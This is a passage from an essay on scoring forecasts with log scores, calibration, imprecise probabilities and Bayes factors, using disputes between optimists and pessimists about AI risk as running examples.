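Yudkowsky's essay includes the case with eight right to show that an overconfident forecaster can still beat one who always says 50%. Someone who says 90% and is right 80% of the time is poorly calibrated, but the answers contain information. Saying 80% throughout would have raised the lead from 2.1 to 2.8 bits. With seven right, the answers are still more accurate than a coin toss, but 90% is so overconfident that the forecaster would have scored better by saying 50% throughout. A forecaster who always says 90% breaks even at about 73% right.

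### Missing answers and questions chosen afterwards

Two forecasters' total log scores are comparable only if they answer the same questions. A log score on a yes-or-no question is never above zero, so someone who answers nothing gets a perfect total. Averaging the scores doesn't solve this, because a forecaster can raise their average by answering only the easy questions. *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, notes that scoring people against the community average has a similar flaw, since it encourages them to answer only when they think they know better than the community.

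Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If one side might skip questions, it is better to agree in advance on a default forecast for the blanks. With a default of 50%, for instance, a camp loses one bit for each yes-or-no question it skips. Dropping every question that one side skipped would be simplest, but a camp could then protect itself by skipping the questions on which it expects to do badly.

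Choosing questions after the event distorts the total scores more. Suppose that, of 100 AI products, ten cause a serious accident within a year. An alarmed forecaster gave each product a 90% chance of an accident, and a calm one gave each 10%. Over all 100 products, the calm forecaster leads by 254 bits. If a journalist looks up only the forecasts for the ten products that had accidents, the alarmed forecaster leads by 32 bits.

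Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper, so forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe. Optimists could exploit the same flaw by counting only the products that caused no trouble. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and checking how often the event followed. Here, that means checking all 100 cases in which the alarmed forecaster said 90%, which included ten accidents.

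The selection can be harder to spot when someone writes the questions from news reports. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined question sets built this way to test AI forecasting in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. News reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't, and some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They judged that over 90% of the questions in one set were like this.

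Paleka and colleagues also warn about questions that can resolve early in only one direction. In 2025, a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could have resolved only as "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. "Will AI cause a major disaster before 2040?" has the opposite bias, because someone scoring it in 2026 could record a "yes" but would have to wait until 2040 for a "no". They therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the scoring date. Rival AI forecasters would be safest agreeing on the questions, the closing dates and the scoring rule before anyone knows the results.

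### Correlated questions and the chance to update

The ten questions in the table were unrelated. Suppose instead that they all ask, in different words, whether a company's next model will outperform its last one. They must all have the same answer, and if both forecasters know this, ten right answers are no more evidence than one. The 90% forecaster's lead is then 0.85 bits. Adding up ten separate scores to get 8.5 bits would count the same evidence ten times.

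Most links between questions are looser. Suppose a forecaster thinks testers at each of two laboratories have a 50% chance of finding more deception by AI systems this year, and that the two results have a 90% chance of agreeing. The joint forecast is 45% for an increase at both, 45% for no increase at either, and 5% for each mixed result.

| Result | Separate scores added | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
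| More deception at both | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| More at the first only | −2.0 | −4.3 |

With separate, or marginal, scores, the forecaster gets no credit if the predicted connection holds and no penalty if it fails. *Better together?* (2017) compares the two calculations. If the forecaster updates after each result, the scores add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, but without updating the total is just the sum of the separate log probabilities. The two totals are sure to be equal only if the forecaster treats the results as independent.

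The remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an increase at the second laboratory if there is one at the first, and the probability if there isn't. The log score depends only on the probability of the combination that occurred, so forecasters don't have to list every combination, and twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million. McCutcheon gives the example of a knockout tournament with 64 players, which has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. A forecaster who gives odds for each match, round by round, supplies only 63 probabilities.

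If forecasters gave only marginal probabilities, a scorer cannot work out their joint forecasts. The scorer can instead group closely linked questions and count each group as one, which is crude but avoids treating ten versions of one result as ten results.

Correlation also makes it easier to win by luck. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. If this person picks a winner and bases every other answer on that guess, they have an even chance of an excellent score and a better chance of topping a league table than an honest forecaster. Someone could do the same with AI by assuming very fast progress in every answer. Honest forecasts still earn the best log score on average, but a prize for first place doesn't reward honesty, and a lead built on one lucky guess is weak evidence of skill.

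The score is also misleading if forecasters can't revise their predictions as results come in. In the Mercury example, if supporters of the adjustable theory had been forced to keep their original range for the second measurement, relativity would have gained another 36 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1. The total would have been ten bits instead of 5.5, with the extra 4.5 bits coming entirely from not letting those supporters use the first measurement to narrow their range.

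Both sides should therefore be free to revise their forecasts up to the same deadline before each result, and the scorer should use each side's last forecast. This is harder to arrange when one side has published its forecasts in a book and the other updates them every week on a website. The scorer can then use the website's forecasts from the date the book came out. That comparison is fair as of that date, but it leaves out anything either side has learned since.

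## Honest uncertainty compared with empty predictions

In the ten-question example, the forecaster who said 50% throughout lost whenever the rival, who said 90%, got eight or more answers right. Losing doesn't show that 50% was a poor forecast. If nobody could have predicted the answers better than chance, 50% was the best forecast available, and the rival had only about a 5% chance of getting that many right.

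To take luck out of the comparison, one can work out what a forecast earns on average. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected log score in bits is

$$S(q;p)=p\log_2 q+(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

Because the log score is proper, this is highest when $q=p$.

| True chance | Saying 50% | Saying 90% | Saying the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.74 | −1.00 |
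| 70% | −1.00 | −1.10 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

On a toss-up, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.74 bits better on average than one who says 90%. If the event really has a 90% chance, the forecaster who says 90% scores 0.53 bits better on average. Over ten toss-ups, someone who says 90% each time should expect to fall 7.4 bits behind someone who admits to not knowing, a Bayes factor of about 165.

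The last column, without its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the event, the number of bits that even a forecaster who knows the true chance loses on average. The gap between that column and either of the others is the average number of extra bits a forecaster loses by saying $q$ when the true chance is $p$. This gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, as Gneiting and Raftery explain, is the divergence associated with the log score. It is never negative, so nobody can expect to score better than a forecaster who states the true chances.

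A low score is therefore evidence against a hypothesis only if some rival scored higher. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky gives the example of tossing a fair coin twenty times. The hypothesis that the coin is fair assigns a probability of about one in a million to whatever sequence comes up, but nobody concludes from this that the coin is crooked. If someone had written down the exact sequence in a sealed envelope beforehand, people should start to wonder whether the coin is fair, unless that person had sealed a million envelopes.

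An optimist or pessimist about AI risk who puts 50% on some outcome for next year's AI systems may be reporting all that anyone can know. A rival who makes a more confident prediction can expect to score better only by knowing something this forecaster doesn't.

### As sharp as calibration allows

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities they were given, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. This is easy to achieve with no knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's 2017 podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*, Aguirre, a physicist, pointed out that people who give everything a 50% chance will never be terribly wrong or terribly right.

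Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They showed why both parts matter with a simulated weather service. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. Four imaginary forecasters predicted the outcome:

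- The ideal forecaster knew the state and used the correct bell curve.
- The climatological forecaster ignored the state and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster knew the state but blended the correct curve with a copy shifted to one side, chosen at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, passed each job at random to one of three students. One always aimed too high, one too low, and the third used too wide a curve.

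| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average log penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

All four pass the calibration check almost perfectly, even though every forecast from Hamill's students was wrong in some way. The errors cancel out in the tally. The log score does separate the forecasters, and puts the ideal one ahead of the climatological one by about half a bit per round. (The penalties in the table use natural logarithms.)

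The climatological forecaster is honest but uninformed. Similarly, someone who uses only the record of past AI systems to predict how often each new one will deceive its users could be well calibrated for years. Someone who also understood how developers had trained each system could give narrower but equally well-calibrated ranges.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than a lack of information. Yudkowsky's essay describes a person who gives odds of "a million to one" on each of 100 answers and gets 90 of them right. Listeners can read those odds as "nine to one" and have a calibrated source. They can't do this for a forecaster who says 50% to everything, because those answers contain no information.

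### Telling a wide forecast from an empty one

Here are two invented statements about a test that a company will run on its next AI system.

- **Wide:** "I am 90% sure that the system will deceive users in between 1% and 30% of trials. If the company trains it against a deception detector, I am 90% sure of 1% to 8%. If not, I am 90% sure of 8% to 30%."
- **Empty:** "As AI systems become more capable they will become more deceptive, although they will often hide it."

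An optimist could write an equally empty statement, such as "problems will appear, and developers will fix them in time."

Five questions help distinguish honest uncertainty from an empty prediction, and the most important is whether the forecaster stated the probabilities before the result. An empty prediction that a system is deceptive seems to fit both a high rate of observed deception and a low one, since a deceptive system might hide its deception. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described the same pattern in 1631. A bad life was taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so was a good one, since witches were said to take care to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky, who retells this, notes that someone watching a single trial would hear only half of the argument.

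Probability theory forbids this. The probability of a hypothesis $H$ before a test has to equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result:

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)$$

If a high rate would raise the probability of $H$, a low rate must lower it. But a forecaster could feel that either rate "fits" $H$, so the forecaster has to commit to numbers before seeing the result.

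The wide statement gives only a 10% probability to rates below 1% or above 30%, so it could turn out badly wrong, whereas the empty one excludes no rate. Yudkowsky gives an example with possible results from 0 to 99. A precise theory assigns 90% probability to exactly 51, a vague theory assigns 90% to the fifties, and a know-nothing theory assigns every number the same probability. If the result is 51, the evidence favours the precise theory over the vague one by 10 to 1, and the vague one over the know-nothing theory by 9 to 1. If three experiments give 52, 51 and 58, the evidence favours the vague theory over each of the others by more than 700 to 1.

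Sometimes a forecast excludes little about single events and a great deal about totals. Someone who gives 50% to each toss of a coin is also about 96% sure of getting between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses. On the podcast, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to trade stocks by algorithm, made the same point about traffic: nobody can tell where one driver is going, but the morning jam on the way into San Francisco is easy to predict. A forecaster who can't predict individual AI incidents should therefore still try to predict how many there will be. (Being definite about where AI development ends and vague about the path there is a separate problem.)

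A forecaster with some understanding of causes can usually narrow the range once someone specifies the conditions. The wide statement includes narrower ranges for specific conditions, but the empty one would be the same whether or not the company used a detector. This test is less decisive than the others because some honest forecasts can't be narrowed. For example, an ordinary observer couldn't name any condition that would change the 50% forecast for a coin toss.

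As Critch pointed out, calibration is a property of a forecaster rather than of a single forecast, so checking it takes a long track record. Of twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain the outcome, and a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1% chance of getting fourteen or fewer. Intervals that contain the outcome too often are also miscalibrated, though this takes more forecasts to detect. If sixty out of sixty outcomes fall inside someone's 90% intervals, the intervals are almost certainly too wide.

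A range of probabilities for a yes-or-no event can avoid this check altogether. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts such ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If a forecaster gives a range of 20% to 60% for each of ten events, two to six of them should happen. A forecaster who gives 0 to 100% for each event always passes, because any number from none to ten is allowed.

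Finally, does the forecaster accept the loss when a sharper rival is right? Suppose the forecaster's overall range for the deception rate is 1% to 30%, and a rival is 90% sure the rate is between 4% and 8%. Both spread their probability evenly inside their ranges and the remainder evenly outside. If the rate is 6%, both ranges contain it, but the rival scores 2.9 bits higher, so the forecaster can't call this a draw. If the company did use a detector, the forecaster's narrower range for that case can be scored instead, which reduces the loss to 0.8 bits. If the rate is 20%, the overall forecast scores 4.9 bits higher than the rival's.

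A theory with loose predictions that passes these tests can beat a much more exact one. In the nineteenth century, physicists who did not know about nuclear reactions calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years. The theory of evolution implied only roughly that life had needed hundreds of millions of years or more, but it was right. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that theories with loose predictions can still earn strong support. On yes-or-no questions, someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time gains an average of 0.28 bits per question over someone who always says 50%, and so needs about 36 unrelated questions to build up ten bits. Neither AI camp can count on having that many soon, so loose theories of AI may remain neither confirmed nor ruled out for a long time, which would not be a flaw in them.

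### When a single probability seems too definite

Some philosophers object that a single number hides the difference between knowing that the odds are even and knowing nothing. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates this with the chance of drawing a black marble from each of three urns, which hold 100 marbles each. The balanced urn has 50 black marbles and 50 white. The mixed urn has only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. The marbles in the mystery urn could be any colour.

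The probability of drawing black from the balanced urn is 50%. Treating black and white alike gives 50% for the mixed urn too, which makes it look as if we know just as much about that urn. For the mystery urn, the probability is 50% if the options are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

A single distribution can represent uncertainty about the mixed urn. Suppose someone treats every possible number of black marbles, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, and puts each marble back after drawing it. The first draw has a 50% chance of being black, as with the balanced urn. But ten black draws in a row have a probability of 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for the balanced urn. The forecast also changes more in response to evidence because the mix is unknown, and a single black draw raises the chance of another to 67%.

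The mystery urn is a harder case, and I think it is closer to the dispute about superintelligence, because there is no agreed list of the ways such a system might behave.

The proposed alternative is imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion and update it by Bayes' rule. A forecaster might give an AI disaster a probability of "5% to 60%", meaning that the evidence does not favour any number in that range over another.

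This makes scoring difficult. Suppose a rival forecasts 20%. The Bayes factor for the imprecise forecaster against the rival lies between 0.25 and 3 if the disaster happens, and between 0.5 and 1.2 if it doesn't. Both ranges include 1, so nobody can tell which forecaster gained. The encyclopedia also reports a proof that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. A strictly proper score always makes the truthful report the one best choice.

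Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, found a way around this. The person who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster which rules might settle disagreements among the probabilities in the set, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case, and how likely each rule is. Scoring the forecast by one of these rules, drawn at random, then rewards truthful reports. This could work for a government agency that commissions forecasts about AI, but optimists and pessimists arguing in public have no common client to set the rules.

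The greater problem is that evidence can't narrow a wide enough set of probabilities. If the set includes every probability between 0 and 100%, the prior odds range from almost zero to arbitrarily large, and multiplying them all by a Bayes factor of 1,000 leaves the same range. Vallinder gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Someone who began with the widest possible set still can't narrow down the probability of heads on the next toss.

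Cutting off the extremes doesn't help by itself. Suppose every distribution in the set starts with a chance of heads between 10% and 90%. The set can still include one that starts at 20% and gives that value as much weight as 100,000 earlier tosses. After the 1,000 real tosses, it has moved only to 20.3%. Vallinder proves that for every value in the original range, some distribution of this kind will still give that value, however the tosses land.

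Limiting how slowly the distributions may move does work. If none of them gives its starting point more weight than two tosses, a set that began by covering almost the whole range from 0 to 100% narrows to between 49.9% and 50.1%. The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the encyclopedia, similarly remarks that nearly empty starting beliefs can lead to reasonable conclusions even though completely empty ones can't. Seamus Bradley goes further, arguing that some imprecise models meet the demands of learning and coherence better than single distributions do.

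Vallinder replies that such limits go beyond the evidence, which the advocates of sets had wanted to avoid. The philosopher James M. Joyce, one of those advocates, accepts that people who know nothing about a coin can't learn its bias, because they have no view about what the tosses would show. His position is consistent, but the same position on AI risk would be empty despite its modesty, and someone who held it could not learn from any number of tests.

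One compromise is to publish both a range and a single best guess. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Lyon to add such a guess to the set. An AI forecaster who did this could be scored on the best guess, and readers could see from the range how much that guess depended on where the forecaster started.

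## How the assumed width of a hypothesis changes the penalty

To score a broad hypothesis, somebody has to decide how broad it was, and the data may give little help with that. Jefferys and Berger described the adjustable theory of Mercury's orbit with a bell curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds a century, and conceded that the figure seemed rather arbitrary. Other widths give these results:

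| Width of the adjustable theory (arc-seconds) | Its density at the measured 41.6 | Bayes factor for relativity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000095 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 0.0023 | 69 |
| 41.6 | 0.0058 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 0.0056 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 44 |
| 500 | 0.00080 | 203 |
| 5,000 | 0.000080 | 2,000 |

At large widths, the Bayes factor grows in proportion to the width, but the width hardly affects what the theory's supporters believe after the measurement. A supporter who started with a width of 50 would now put Mercury's shift at 41.5, give or take 2, and one who started with 5,000 would put it at 41.6, give or take 2. Yet the evidence against the theory is 70 times stronger with the larger width. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) warns astronomers who study planets around other stars about the same effect.

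A width that is too small also penalizes the theory. With a width of 10, the measured shift lies four standard deviations from zero, where the curve's density is almost zero. The density at 41.6 is greatest when the curve's standard deviation, including measurement error, is also 41.6, and the Bayes factor for relativity then reaches its minimum of 27.8. This lower bound applies to every bell curve centred on zero, and it is fair because it lets the theory's supporters choose the width that suits them best, even after seeing the measurement.

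Jefferys and Berger also dropped the assumption of a bell curve. For any curve that is symmetric about zero and never rises with distance from zero, relativity still leads by at least 15 to 1. The curve of this kind that most favours the adjustable theory is flat between about −46 and 46. Both bounds depend on centring the curve on zero, which Jefferys and Berger justified by the success of Newton's theory elsewhere. If the adjustable theory's supporters could centre the curve anywhere, they could choose a very narrow one around 41.6, and their theory would slightly lead relativity.

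### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Width matters more when the sharp hypothesis is a single point inside the range of the diffuse one. Suppose a developer tries a new training method on an AI system, and testers measure how much a deception score changes on each of $n$ tasks. The sharp hypothesis is that the average change is exactly zero. The diffuse hypothesis gives the average change a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Results on individual tasks vary around the average with standard deviation $\sigma$.

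Let $z$ be the distance of the observed average from zero in standard errors, where one standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The Bayes factor for the point hypothesis over the diffuse one is then

$$B_{01}=\sqrt{1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\exp\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}\right]$$

Many researchers would use a significance test instead. They would calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average is zero, and reject the point hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. For $z=2.5$ the p-value is 0.012, whatever the number of tasks. The Bayes factor does depend on the number of tasks:

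| Width of the diffuse hypothesis | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.1\sigma$ | 0.30 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| $\tau=\sigma$ | 0.46 | 4.4 | 44 |
| $\tau=10\sigma$ | 4.4 | 44 | 439 |

In the middle row, 100 tasks favour the diffuse hypothesis by about 2 to 1, but a million tasks favour the point by 44 to 1. The significance test rejects the point hypothesis both times. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley. (Jeffreys, who worked with Wrinch on simplicity, is a different person from the Jefferys of the Mercury calculation.)

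The Occam factor explains the reversal. The likelihood ratio between the best-fitting value in the diffuse hypothesis and zero is $e^{z^2/2}$, or about 23 to 1, regardless of the number of tasks. But more data narrow the range of values that fit, so the Occam factor falls from about 1/10 with 100 tasks to 1/1,000 with a million. Multiplying 23 by 1/1,000 gives a Bayes factor of about 1/44.

Wagenmakers and Ly's *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2021) adapts an example from I. J. Good to show why this makes sense. A bag holds ten balls, some white and some black, and someone repeatedly draws one and puts it back. Drawing 120 white balls in 200 tries gives a p-value of about 0.006 against an even mix, and so does drawing 9,690 in 19,000. But in the longer series only 51% of the draws are white, and the nearest alternative to five white balls is six, which would give about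 60%. The longer series is therefore overwhelming evidence for the even mix, although the p-values are the same.

The answer can depend heavily on the assumed width. For example, Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, discusses an experiment on a person who claimed to influence a random-number machine by extrasensory perception. In 104,490,000 trials the machine produced 52,263,471 ones, or 50.018%, which is 3.6 standard errors above 50%. A significance test decisively rejects chance. But Jefferys calculated a Bayes factor of about 12 in favour of chance, using a rival hypothesis that spread its probability evenly over every proportion of ones from 0 to 100%.

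That range includes people who can make the machine produce only ones, which few believers in such powers would expect. If the rival hypothesis had covered only proportions from 49% to 51%, the same data would have favoured it over chance by about 4 to 1, so the choice of range alone can determine which hypothesis the evidence favours. Extrasensory perception would still be unlikely, because its prior probability is tiny and a slight fault in the machine would explain the result just as well.

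### Widening the range without new data

In the table of Bayes factors, the number of tasks increases across each row and the width of the diffuse hypothesis increases down each column. The same numbers appear in both directions because the formula depends on $n$ and $\tau$ only through $n\tau^2/\sigma^2$, so a range ten times as wide has the same effect as a hundred times as many tasks.

People often confuse the effect of width with the effect of sample size, and Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, blames leading statisticians for some of the confusion. Lindley's 1957 paper was about sample size, and its formula left out the width of the diffuse hypothesis by mistake. Later that year Maurice Bartlett corrected the formula and pointed out that if the range becomes infinitely wide, the point hypothesis gets a probability of 1 whatever the data, which he called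 a "silly answer". According to Wagenmakers and Ly, Jeffreys had noticed this in 1935 and concluded that the test requires some previous knowledge of the range.

The effects deserve different reactions. When the number of tasks rises from 100 to a million and $z$ stays at 2.5, the observed change shrinks from $\sigma/4$ to $\sigma/400$. The result is closer to zero, so it is reasonable for the point hypothesis to gain. In Bartlett's case the data stay the same, and the point hypothesis gains only because someone has assumed a wider range for its rival.

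Bartlett's effect can also change a conclusion when the range is finite. Lovric (2025) proved in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that whenever $z$ is above 1, there is exactly one width at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring a real change to favouring no change. With 100 tasks and $z=2.5$, that width is 2.26 times $\sigma$, so any narrower range favours a real change and any wider one favours no change. In another example, with 5,000 observations and $z=1.96$, increasing the width from 0.05 to 2 raises the Bayes factor for the point hypothesis from 0.62 to 20.7, a 33-fold difference.

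### What statisticians concluded

Lindley thought the Bayesian answer was right and that the paradox discredited treating a fixed significance level as a fixed amount of evidence. Wagenmakers and Ly go further and argue that any sensible measure of evidence must behave this way, since 500 heads in 1,000 tosses support a fair coin more strongly than 5 in 10.

Bartlett tried to avoid this problem by considering how researchers plan experiments. People who expect a small effect collect more data, so a large sample suggests that they expected a narrow range of effects, and one might let the width shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This would hold the Bayes factor at 0.46 in the deception example for any number of tasks. Wagenmakers and Ly object that data could then never convincingly support the point hypothesis. In the example, even a measured change of exactly zero on a million tasks would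 favour it by only 10 to 1. They add that people collect large samples for many other reasons, such as having the money or being able to gather data cheaply online.

They also answer the complaint that if the paradox appears, the range must have been too wide. The complaint is true in a sense, because the excess width causes the diffuse hypothesis to lose. But anyone can say the range was too wide after seeing a result close to zero, and if that were a valid excuse, no data could ever count against the diffuse hypothesis.

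Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, sees nothing paradoxical in Bartlett's effect either. He reasons that someone who is completely undecided about what a hypothesis implies has no grounds for choosing it over a definite rival, so it is correct to reject it. He concludes that such tests should not use unlimited ranges. Robert later became more critical of Bayes factors in general, and Lovric quotes a 2016 complaint that the standard choice of width "involves arbitrariness to a rather high degree".

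Sprenger finds both sides unsatisfactory. Significance tests don't distinguish a trivial effect from an important one, while Bayesians have trouble justifying a substantial prior probability for one exact value when nearby values are almost as believable. Scientists usually know that the effect isn't exactly zero and want to know whether zero is a good enough approximation. Sprenger therefore favours José Bernardo's method, which estimates how much assuming a zero effect would worsen predictions of future data, as measured by the log score. Researchers give up the assumption only if this expected loss is too large.

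Lovric also quotes Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who called the paradox "really a problem without a solution". Robert reports that Gelman and colleagues avoid it in practice by checking a fitted model's predictions against the data. This is consistent with Gelman's exchange with MacKay, in which he preferred to keep an effect in the model and estimate its size.

Lovric proposes replacing the exact value with a small interval around it that covers effects too small to matter. Bayesian and frequentist results then no longer conflict in large samples, provided the significance test also uses the interval. Wagenmakers and Ly had already shown, in answer to earlier objections to exact values, that the paradox remains in a weaker form if the sceptic's hypothesis is a narrow bell curve around zero. For a fixed $z$, the evidence for the narrow curve then levels off at the ratio of the two curves'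 widths as data accumulate, instead of growing without limit. If one curve is ten times as wide as the other, the evidence in a very large sample can favour the narrower one by at most about 10 to 1.

Their version is closer to disputes about AI, where hardly anyone predicts an exact value. The size of the penalty then depends on two widths, and a critic has to justify both.

### Who writes down the range

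Suppose an optimist predicts that AI-assisted fraud will cost a country between $1 billion and $2 billion next year, with the probability spread evenly over that range. A pessimist says only that the losses will be "serious". The losses are $1.5 billion, and the optimist's allies want to know how many bits the pessimist has lost.

An analyst must first choose a range for "serious". If the analyst assumes that the pessimist considered every amount from zero to $10 billion equally likely, the Bayes factor for the optimist is 10. With the same words and the same facts, a ceiling of $100 billion makes it 100, and a ceiling of $1 trillion makes it 1,000, or ten bits. Over ten unrelated questions, making every range ten times as wide adds 33 bits to the pessimist's loss. Lovric compares this freedom to choose the range to hacking, because an analyst can "prove" any point hypothesis by making its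 rival vague enough.

A critic can also produce a large penalty by assuming a narrow range, as the Mercury table showed at a width of 10. If the critic takes "serious" to mean losses of about $50 billion, the pessimist made a precise prediction that was badly wrong. Calling a theory of AI risk unfalsifiable in effect assigns it a very wide range, while saying that existing AI systems have refuted it assigns it a narrow one. In either case, the critic should explain where the range came from.

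After the figure is out, the pessimist's friends could likewise say that "serious" obviously meant $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, which would put the pessimist ahead of the optimist by 5 to 1. Pessimists could also choose a convenient range for the prediction of an optimist who has said only that developers will fix problems in time.

A pessimist who declines to name a range has not claimed that every figure up to a trillion dollars is equally plausible. Robert's argument might still seem to justify the critic's trillion-dollar ceiling, because such a pessimist has arguably not earned a better range. But the pessimist's heavy loss then comes from the very wide range the critic chose for them.

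### Ways of limiting the choice

The most direct remedy is to ask the person who holds the view for the range before the result is known. The log score gives them a reason to state it honestly, and the range stays fixed even if it later looks too wide. This works well for new questions but is much harder for a book that came out years ago, because its authors now know much of what happened.

For old claims, it is often better to calculate a bound over a class of ranges. In the fraud example, suppose the pessimist's prediction is spread evenly over any range that starts at zero and includes the actual figure. The ceiling most favourable to the pessimist is $1.5 billion, which still leaves the optimist ahead by 1.5 to 1. The optimist can therefore claim a lead of at least 0.6 bits without guessing which ceiling the pessimist had in mind, compared with ten bits at the trillion-dollar ceiling.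 If critics reported such bounds, many of the penalties they claim would be small.

A bound can settle the matter, as it did for Mercury, where relativity won at every width, but it doesn't in the deception example. With $z=2.5$, the most favourable bell curve centred on zero gives 5.5 to 1 for a real change, while wide enough curves give arbitrarily large odds for no change. Without an agreed width, the data establish only that the evidence for a change can't be stronger than 5.5 to 1. A bound also depends on the class of ranges it covers, which people can dispute, although it is usually easier to agree that a range should start at zero than to agree on where it should end.

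When no bound determines the width, researchers can at least report the result at several widths. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, did this when it compared variants of the conversations with a baseline. For a variant called "Just-the-Facts", the Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 4.56, 9.11 and 17.70 at widths of 10, 20 and 40, roughly doubling each time the width doubled. For a variant without facts, the Bayes factor in favour of a difference fell from 38.5 to 9.3 over the same widths. None of the comparisons changed direction, so readers can trust the direction of each result even if they would have chosen another width.

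Partial Bayes factors use some of the data to narrow the range and the rest to compare the hypotheses. If the first measurement of Mercury is used only to narrow the adjustable theory's range, the imagined second measurement favours relativity by 1.6 to 1 whether the original width was 50, 500 or 5,000. The first measurement alone favoured relativity by 29, 203 and 2,000 to 1 at those widths.

There are several versions. Intrinsic Bayes factors use small training samples taken from the data. Fractional Bayes factors use all the data but raise the likelihood to a small power $b$, so that a fraction $b$ of the information goes into setting the range. For the deception example, starting from a completely flat range, this gives

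$$B_{01}=\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\,\exp\left[-\frac{z^2}{2}(1-b)\right]$$

The width no longer appears in the formula, which removes Bartlett's effect, but someone must now choose $b$, the fraction of the information used to set the range. With 100 tasks and $z=2.5$, the Bayes factor is 0.45 if $b$ is 1% and 0.19 if $b$ is 10%. This choice matters less than the width did, because the Bayes factor can't grow to infinity through $b$ unless $b$ goes to zero. As Lovric notes, these methods don't remove Lindley's effect. If $b$ is always one task's share of the information, the Bayes factor at the same $z$ still rises to 4.4 with 10,000 tasks and 44 with a million.

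For AI forecasts, the training data could be everything that happened up to an agreed date. Both camps would then state new ranges and count only predictions about later events. This avoids arguing over what "serious" meant in an old essay, but it also discards the evidence from a theory's early successes, which can be most of the evidence. The first measurement of Mercury favoured relativity over the adjustable theory by 28.6 to 1. A hundred more of the same quality, averaging exactly what relativity predicted, would have favoured it over the updated adjustable theory by less than 13 to 1.

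## Models that agree about everything before a catastrophe

Two hypotheses that gave the same probability to what happened, like the sharp model and its twin, have no Occam penalty relative to each other, however wide their ranges were. Much of the dispute about AI may be like this. A pessimist and an optimist could both expect companies to keep building more capable systems, most of those systems to behave well most of the time, and developers to fix many of the faults they find. They would then disagree only about what happens once AI systems are much stronger than humans.

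Popper thought such cases were devastating for Bayesians. According to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), he argued that evidence equally compatible with two theories can never change which one a Bayesian prefers, and that whatever the evidence, every theory has a rival that the evidence can't distinguish from it. His example was Newton's theory of gravity against Einstein's on the evidence available in 1917. This is an odd example, because Mercury's orbit already favoured relativity, even over an adjustable version of Newton's theory. Two theories can seem to agree on the evidence only because nobody has worked out what each one implies.

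### Untestable compared with what

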